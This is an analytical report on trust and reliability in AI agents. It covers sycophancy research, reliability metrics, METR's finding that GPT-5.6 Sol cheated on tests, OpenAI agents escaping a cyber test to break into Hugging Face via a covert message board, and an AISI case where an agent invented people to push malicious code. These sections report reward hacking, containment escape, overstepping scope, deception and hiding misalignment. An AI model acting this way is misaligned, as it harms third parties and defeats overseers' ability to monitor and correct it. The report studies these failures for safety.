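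odds after = odds before × (0.5¹⁰) / (0.2⁵ × 0.8⁵) ≈ odds before × 9.3.

If she began with even odds, she is now 90% sure of something false. A typical fair sample would contain two late flights, and the same calculation would make her only 13% sure. Her only mistake was trusting that the assistant had chosen the examples fairly.

Together, these studies moderately support the claim that an assistant can win undeserved trust by agreeing with users. They provide much less evidence about names, avatars or voices, which either an agreeable or a blunt assistant can have.

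### When "I'm not sure" helps

First-person speech is one of the human-like features that worry the DeepMind authors, but it can also reduce over-trust. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were right for half the questions. For some participants, the researchers added a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" to the start of half the answers, chosen at random regardless of whether they were right.

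This is one of the few experiments here that measured reliance, by recording whether participants gave the same answer as the AI. When the AI expressed no uncertainty, participants agreed with it 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. When it used the first-person phrases, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker, statistically insignificant effects.

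Because exactly half of the AI's answers were right, these figures give a rough estimate of over-reliance:

share of wrong answers accepted = agreement − accuracy + 0.5.

By this formula, participants accepted about 67% of wrong answers without the first-person phrases and 52% with them. They still accepted nearly all of the right answers. The percentages come from a fitted statistical model, so they are approximate, but they agree with Kim and colleagues' own finding that the gain came from less reliance on wrong answers.

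Since the phrases were random, they carried no information about which answers were wrong. They probably worked by making people more careful in general. Participants said that when the AI sounded unsure, they relied on it less and searched the internet more often. They still did no better than people without the AI, who got 74.2% right, though the AI was wrong half the time. The phrases also didn't make the system seem more human. The experiment is a good argument against banning first-person speech altogether, but it doesn't show that seeming human improves calibration.

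In its design guidance, Microsoft recommends expressing uncertainty in the first person. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and advises developers to test them with their own users.

A developer that goes by what users like may still drop these phrases. Kim and colleagues found that people who saw them were less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, instead of 3.25). In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that the human ratings developers use to train models are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. They also found that models seldom expressed uncertainty, even when their answers were wrong. When they prompted models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

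### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update gave more weight to users' approval and led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

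OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thought had gone wrong. In part of its training, a model learns to produce answers that score well on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

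Some invented scores show how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w, the flattering answer wins when

0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.9(1 − w) + 0.4w, that is, when w > 0.44.

At a weight of 40%, training still favours honesty. At 50%, it favours flattery, although neither answer has changed.

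OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before the release. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the favourable results over these impressions and released the update because users in the trial liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

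The trial measured how much users liked the model, which is at best evidence of how much they trusted it. OpenAI treated the result as evidence that the model was good enough to release. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and approval can be a reasonable guide when users can see at once whether an answer works, but it is a poor guide when mistakes appear only later. A traveller may give a thumbs-up to a cheerful booking confirmation and discover at the airport that the ticket is for the wrong month. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI accepted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

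The incident shows a weakness of reliability assurance in practice. OpenAI had tests, a user trial and expert reviewers, but it had not tested for sycophancy. The incident also illustrates DeepMind's point that users depend on the developer. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance and published too little about what had changed. The company promised to test for sycophancy, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good, and to explain future updates more fully.

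The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about training than Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish figures separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Still, the problem arose in a real product, and OpenAI had not set out to create a sycophantic model.

### Agents that carry out tasks

Almost all of this research concerns conversation. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of what people want to hand over to AI agents, notes that in most earlier work on trust, a human made the decision and the AI assisted. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), which examined students' trust in a general-purpose agent, explains that when an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether it did the job correctly. The study's five tasks differed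 in privacy, stakes and how easily the user could undo the result. In their experiment with flawed plans, He and colleagues also used an agent, but they varied how much control users had, not how human-like the agent seemed.

Some of the findings probably matter less for agents, because a user who leaves an agent running overnight doesn't hear its voice or read its friendly remarks while it works. Its manner can still affect her when she decides what to delegate and when she reads its plan or report.

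A loss of accuracy could matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent acts on its mistakes. Suppose a user asks her AI travel agent to book a flight and adds that she doesn't think she needs a visa. If she is wrong, a chatbot that agrees with her gives bad advice that she might still check, but an agent that agrees may buy a non-refundable ticket. Ibrahim and colleagues' results make this a reasonable worry, but their experiments tested answers to questions, and an agent might avoid the error by looking up the visa rules.

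Experiments that vary how human-like an agent seems while it carries out tasks are hard to find. Researchers could test the effect directly by planting errors, as Anthropic did in its test of permission prompts, and comparing how many errors users catch when the same agent has a warm manner and when it has a plain one.

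## Measuring whether an agent is reliable

Under reliability assurance, people give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why this definition is hard to apply to AI agents. An agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way, so people may disagree about whether it failed. It may also come across any web page, tool or instruction, so nobody can list in advance the conditions it will face. Testers therefore use simpler measures, and the same agent can look dependable on one and poor on another.

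### Succeeding on average and succeeding every time

The simplest measure of reliability is average success, the share of attempts that succeed. But a user who gives an agent eight similar tasks may need all eight to succeed. If the agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score for agents called pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. The benchmark tests agents on customer service for a shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer, the agent looks up and changes records, and a program compares the final database with the only correct outcome. Programmers already had pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt in k succeeds. That suits code, because a programmer can test eight versions and keep the one that works, but an airline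 needs its agent to succeed with every customer. An agent that succeeds half the time would score 99.6% on pass@8 and 0.4% on pass^8.

OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 score, the chance of succeeding in all eight of eight attempts at the same task, was about 25%. If every task were equally hard, the score would have been about 2%. The actual score was higher because tasks vary in difficulty, and GPT-4o could do some of them nearly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore calculate the chance of k successes in k attempts for each task separately and then average the results.

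This variation matters to users. Suppose two travel agents both succeed 90% of the time. One always fails on trips with more than two stops, which make up a tenth of its work, and never fails otherwise. The other has a 10% chance of failing on any trip. Their pass^8 scores are 90% and 43%. A user of the first agent can learn to book complicated trips herself, but a user of the second can't avoid the failures this way.

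An agent can also break the shop's rules and still leave the database correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it and still pass. The answer key can be wrong too. According to Rabanser and colleagues, later researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

### How long a task an agent can complete

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, reports a different kind of figure, called a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that an agent is expected to complete with a given probability, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has the agent try each task six times and fits a curve to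 show how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of the tasks, and doesn't mean that the agent can work unsupervised for two hours. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure was about the same as for older models.

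These two figures are enough to sketch the rest of the curve. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the 50% horizon and b shows how quickly success falls off. For Claude Opus 4.5, h is 289 minutes, and the 80% figure makes b about 0.58.

| Success rate required | Longest task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | METR's estimate |
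| 80% | 27 min | METR's estimate |
| 90% | about 7 min | Extrapolation |
| 95% | about 2 min | Extrapolation |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | Extrapolation |

The last three rows are only a rough illustration, because small errors in the curve make a large difference at its end. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The table still shows that a headline figure may be far from what a user needs. The travel agent had to succeed about 95% of the time before delegation was worthwhile. By that standard, a model with a horizon of nearly five hours might manage only software tasks that take a person a couple of minutes.

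The estimates also change with METR's choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with a set of 228. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214, although neither model had changed. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. In March, it corrected a calculation error that had affected the published values.

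Estimates of time horizons have become more uncertain as models have improved. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours and that a METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR can find a model's limit only if it has enough tasks that the model can't do, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, with an estimated horizon of about 16 hours, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

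A chart based on 50% success can tell us something about reliable performance, so Marcus goes a little too far in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* when he objects that it gives no information about it. METR finds that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If both horizons double every 131 days, METR's January estimate for the period since 2023, models will take about 15 months to do at 80% success what Claude Opus 4.5 can now do at 50%. The chart may therefore be a reasonable guide to the direction of progress, although a user who needs 95% success has to wait much longer than its headline figure suggests.

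A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. A program can score all of them, and none involves dealing with other agents. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's admission that very few of the tasks are "punishing", so an agent can usually make a mistake and try again, which it often can't do after paying for the wrong flight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data that OpenAI and Google released about their use of AI that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on the chart had predicted. METR itself reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

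### Whether reliability has kept up with capability

Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure reliability separately from average success. They studied how industries such as aviation and nuclear power certify equipment, and divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures in total.

| Dimension | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Low in general; agents tend to repeat the same kinds of action in a different order |
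| Robustness | Whether success survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | High for faults and formats; uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Better on average, but often poor at picking out the tasks it will fail |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks its rules, and how badly | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

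The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that reviewers had checked for errors, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing the web and handling files. Each model did every task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail a fifth of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

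They conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers the same 15 models. Their accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their overall reliability score, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

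Part of this gap comes from how the researchers built the score. For each task, they calculate the consistency of the outcome as

consistency = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds every time scores 1. But a task that fails every time also scores 1. The least accurate agent in the tracker therefore scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, close to the 0.85 of the most accurate. An agent that starts out failing consistently and ends up succeeding consistently gains nothing on this measure, though its users would notice a big improvement. Robustness scores were also high to begin with, so they had little room to rise.

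Even so, the separate measures reveal weaknesses that an average success rate doesn't show. An agent that works alone should recognise a task it is likely to get wrong and hand it to a person. An agent that claims 80% confidence in every booking and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help the user decide which bookings to check. The researchers measure how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent in the tracker scored 0.54. On GAIA, some of the newest models did worse on this measure than earlier ones.

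METR and the Princeton team seem to disagree about reliability because they use the word differently. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes". In METR's sense, an agent is more reliable if fewer errors derail it, which raises its average success. The Princeton team deliberately removed average success from its score. The two teams could both be right that agents now finish more tasks and that their remaining failures are still hard to predict.

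In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that agents working alone where the stakes are high would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. Failures might then be rare enough that their nature wouldn't matter, but the three doubt that agents based on language models are on course for this. They admit that projecting the current trend in a straight line would bring perfect reliability in about three years, but they reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. This expectation is a guess, as they more or less acknowledge.

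They also distinguish assistants whose work a person reviews from agents whose output takes effect immediately. A 90% success rate may be fine for such an assistant but unacceptable for such an agent. This distinction is sensible as long as the person really reviews the work, but the experiments with planted commands and flawed plans give some reason to doubt that people do.

The paper leaves alignment out of its scope. It warns that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals the user doesn't share. For example, a travel agent that steered every user to the same sponsored hotel would score very well on consistency.

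### Whether cheating counts as success

The Princeton team also found that agents could get the answers to its test. The answers were in a folder the agents could open, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosts a copy of GAIA. The team closed these routes and reran the tests. When an agent looks up the answers, its results don't show users whether it can do the work.

METR encountered this problem on a larger scale in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better score. METR caught Sol cheating more often than it caught any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, Sol extracted hidden source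 code that described the expected answer.

METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because Sol cheated on several of the longest tasks, and discarding those attempts left METR with no data on those tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

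An agent's measured success rate depends on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed without cheating, 30 fail and 20 involve cheating. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The effect was much larger in METR's data because the time horizon depends most on the longest tasks.

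More data of the same kind wouldn't settle how to score attempts in which the model cheated. METR normally counts them as failures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as failure seems right for someone deciding whether to delegate work, because a program that passes its tests by reading them may not do anything useful. But it may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if the shortcut hadn't been there. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming that Sol would have either failed or succeeded, but leaves too little evidence.

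Before choosing, a tester also has to decide which attempts were cheating. METR uses software and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and people then review them. Some cases are clear, but others depend on what the instructions allowed. METR says the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The score therefore depends on a judgement about whether the agent behaved as the person who set the task would have wanted, which is close to what Manzini and colleagues mean by alignment. This complicates reliability assurance, because testers couldn't measure Sol's competence first and leave such questions until later.

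METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on other test results OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. METR was working under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

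### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent avoids these problems and completes 300 test bookings honestly without a single failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n runs without a failure, the limit is roughly

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n.

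One failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Supporting a claim of 99.9% success takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and supporting 99.999% takes about 300,000. A company whose agent handles 10,000 bookings a day could collect 3,000 runs in a few hours, but a user who takes six trips a year would need 500 years.

The calculation assumes the runs are independent. Testers often repeat the same tasks, and 300 runs may be 60 bookings repeated five times each. If an agent's result on a given booking hardly ever varies, the repeats add little information, and success on all 60 bookings shows only that the failure rate is below about 5%. GPT-5 was often this consistent in METR's tests. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

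A clean record is also weak evidence that an agent is free of rare but very costly failures. Suppose a company lets its travel agent book group trips, and once in 2,000 bookings the agent sends a delegation to the wrong city, at a cost of $50,000. These failures cost an average of $25 per booking, more than the $20 that a good booking saved the user. Yet the agent would have an 86% chance of completing 300 test bookings without making this mistake.

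Aviation faces an extreme version of this problem because its target is no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that through testing alone would take three billion hours without an accident, which nobody could fly before certifying a plane. Engineers therefore also analyse how each part might fail and demand the most rigour where failure would be worst. Rabanser and colleagues recommend borrowing such practices for agents, but note that researchers don't yet have an agreed list of the ways agents fail. Until they do, a spending limit probably protects the company better than a few hundred more tests, because it reduces the cost of even a failure nobody has thought of.

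### When use differs from the test

The 1% limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. An airline might rename a field in its booking system or start writing dates in a different order. Most models in the Princeton study performed well despite changes like these, but the researchers tried only a limited range of them. An agent might also do something outside the test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

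An update to the model changes the conditions in a way the user can't see. The 300 clean bookings were made with the old model, so how well they predict the new one's reliability depends on how similar the two are. The newer model will often be better on average, but as the GAIA results show, a more accurate model may be worse at predicting when it will fail. Princeton recommends repeating reliability tests at regular intervals. A deployer could also run both models on the same bookings before switching, and keep human approval for expensive trips until the new model has a record of its own.

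More tests won't help if the agent can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that models were less likely to take covert actions when they reasoned that they were in a test. Testers can reveal a test by accident. In the Princeton study, some folder names included the benchmark's name until the team removed it. If an agent is careful only when it recognises a test, 300 test runs without a failure give no upper limit on how often it will fail in ordinary use.

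METR saw signs of such awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned a good deal about the test environment. METR still found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thinks that tests before release can't establish whether a model that appears to misbehave less has improved or is hiding its behaviour better, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

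## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI agents

In June 2026, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on tests. A month later, agents running on Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model tried to cheat on a much larger scale, breaking into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found in about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

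### From a test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each one gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions prohibited any other method. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

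Some of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. The next day, some agents that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages in a shared service that supplied software. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scoring program.

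That search led them to Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and on 11 July agents got into the company's servers. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, the same day agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for the stolen credentials to be cancelled and was told they already had been. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

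### What the agents were after

METR and Redwood's investigators conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring program and were less interested in stealing answers. OpenAI describes looking up solutions as a primary motive. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because most agents showed both interests. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. On both readings, the agents were trying to pass the test. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's account told Fortune that the agent he had traced "wasn't trying to break things".

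In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated this message as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give it. A few agents refused to take part in the attack. One that the investigators think probably did take part vetoed another agent's plan to email the owner of a private dataset, on the grounds that this would be manipulating a real person. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

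These findings have limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed its seven questions with the investigators. It could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse it. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of motives are therefore rough. The evidence that agents knew they were out of bounds is stronger, because it includes passages the investigators quote directly.

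### The safeguards that failed

Reliability assurance rests on working safeguards, and OpenAI had several opportunities to discover that its own were not working.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the people who led the response in July |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to a test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
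| 4–5 July | The shared service crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and traced the break-in the next day |

OpenAI had other protections that it did not use in this test. It gives its public products standing instructions to stay within bounds, and its coding agent has a second model that can review risky actions. It also used monitors that read models' reasoning on much of its other internal work. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and that the instructions and software around its public products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test.

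Both claims come from OpenAI alone, since the effectiveness of its safeguards was outside the investigators' remit. The company had also improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they had an advantage that they would not have with a new kind of misbehaviour. And a hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when a company runs agents in very large numbers. If each of N agents independently has a chance q of finding a way out, then

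P(at least one gets out) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If 20,000 agents each had a one in 1,000 chance of escaping (these figures are invented), at least one escape would be practically certain. Reducing each agent's chance to one in 100,000 would still leave an 18% risk of at least one escape, and a single escape can be enough for others to follow if the agent can tell them how it got out.

It is mostly right to say that OpenAI simply applied reliability assurance badly, because it left its monitors off and restarted the test two days after finding that agents had taken over a service.

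The isolated test environment is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment. The agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. A safeguard's record therefore depends on which agents have tested it, and the fact that a barrier held against last year's models may be little evidence that it will hold against this year's. This matters little for a spending limit that a bank enforces, but a software safeguard that a skilled agent can examine for days needs a new record whenever the agent improves.

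OpenAI later explained that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident and held back its largest training run until 28 August. It now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in a training run or evaluation. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Containment failed again in September, when a model reached the internet, but the alert came after 15 minutes, whereas the July agents had been online for 11 days before the alert that exposed them.

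Besides adding safeguards, OpenAI began rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and training them to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority over them. This training is meant to change what an agent does when safeguards fail, which suggests that OpenAI no longer expects safeguards to be enough.

### Who was trusting whom

OpenAI's researchers were the agents' only users. Hugging Face, which suffered the damage, had delegated nothing. It was relying on OpenAI to contain the experiments, probably without having thought about it. The four conditions in the DeepMind account describe what a user needs from an assistant and its developer, so they don't fit Hugging Face's position well. The account's call for outside governance fits better, because a company that never chose to deal with an agent can't protect itself by looking for evidence before it delegates.

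OpenAI's researchers had evidence that supported trust in the agents' competence but not in their alignment. METR had already published its findings about Sol. The unreleased model had also learned bad habits in training. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate hidden software broke in, copied the original and received a reward for it. Such cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI measured that rise only when it reviewed old records after the Hugging Face break-in, but some of its staff had known about the message board since May.

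Outsiders couldn't have known about the warnings of May and June, so someone who trusted OpenAI to keep its tests contained may have had good reason to and still have been wrong. The Volkswagen buyer's trust was misplaced in the same way, except that Volkswagen cheated deliberately. Neither report suggests that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack anyone. Its competence to contain and monitor them fell short. Such competence is one of the DeepMind conditions, and reliability assurance also requires it. The incident therefore provides little evidence about the developer's motives, on which the two accounts differ most.

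### Competence and authorised scope

An agent's authorised scope is what the person in charge has permitted it to do, including any limits she would expect it to understand without being told. The July agents were skilled enough to break into a well-defended company but failed to stay within their scope. If an agent is willing to exceed its scope, greater skill lets it do more damage, so misplaced trust in its alignment is more dangerous.

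OpenAI's records contain a rough illustration from 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the same shared service, failed, and left a stray file behind. By July, equally persistent agents could reach the internet, and they broke into another company. The comparison is imperfect because the later agents could also build on one another's discoveries.

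Greater skill can also make overstepping less common. The agents on the message board were overwhelmingly those with tasks that no model had solved, and an agent that can do its job properly has less reason to look for another way. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable than Sol, is better at staying within its authorised scope. What matters is the combination:

expected harm per task = P(agent exceeds its scope) × average harm when it does.

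Suppose a weak agent oversteps once in 100 tasks and does $10 of damage each time, while a stronger one oversteps once in 1,000 tasks and does $10,000 of damage. The stronger agent oversteps less often, but its expected harm is $10 per task, compared with 10 cents for the weak one. So the lesson holds only if the possible damage grows faster than the agent's restraint improves. Limiting what an agent can access helps because it keeps the damage small.

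An agent's ordinary success rate doesn't show whether it respects its scope, because that is tested mainly when it can't succeed within the rules. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to buy a refundable plane ticket for under $500, and none exists. A trustworthy agent would report this and stop, but a careless test might count buying a non-refundable ticket as a success. A better test would include many tasks that the agent can complete only by breaking the rules, and measure how often it stops instead.

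### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

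In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape. It had not told them to leave the public alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. In others, the agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. AISI also admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and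 didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

By subtraction, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35. These figures can't be read as failure rates for the two models, because a single agent took most of the actions during one long effort, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions it had left online. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people and when they believed they were in a simulation.

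### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. GPT-6 Astra could still have improved on Sol, as OpenAI claimed, even though the later model fell short of the company's requirements.

The decision is good evidence for reliability assurance as a working method. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, and it appears to have done so here at a commercial cost. But the tests and the standard were both OpenAI's own. Users can see that the company held one model back, but they can't tell from this how close its released models came to the same limit.

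### From tests to ordinary use

None of these cases shows how often a consumer's agent will exceed its instructions. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some could work far longer than OpenAI's public products allow. Both OpenAI and AISI had switched off protections against cyber misuse and asked the agents to attack software. An AI agent booking travel that can't find a cheap hotel has a different task and different tools. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

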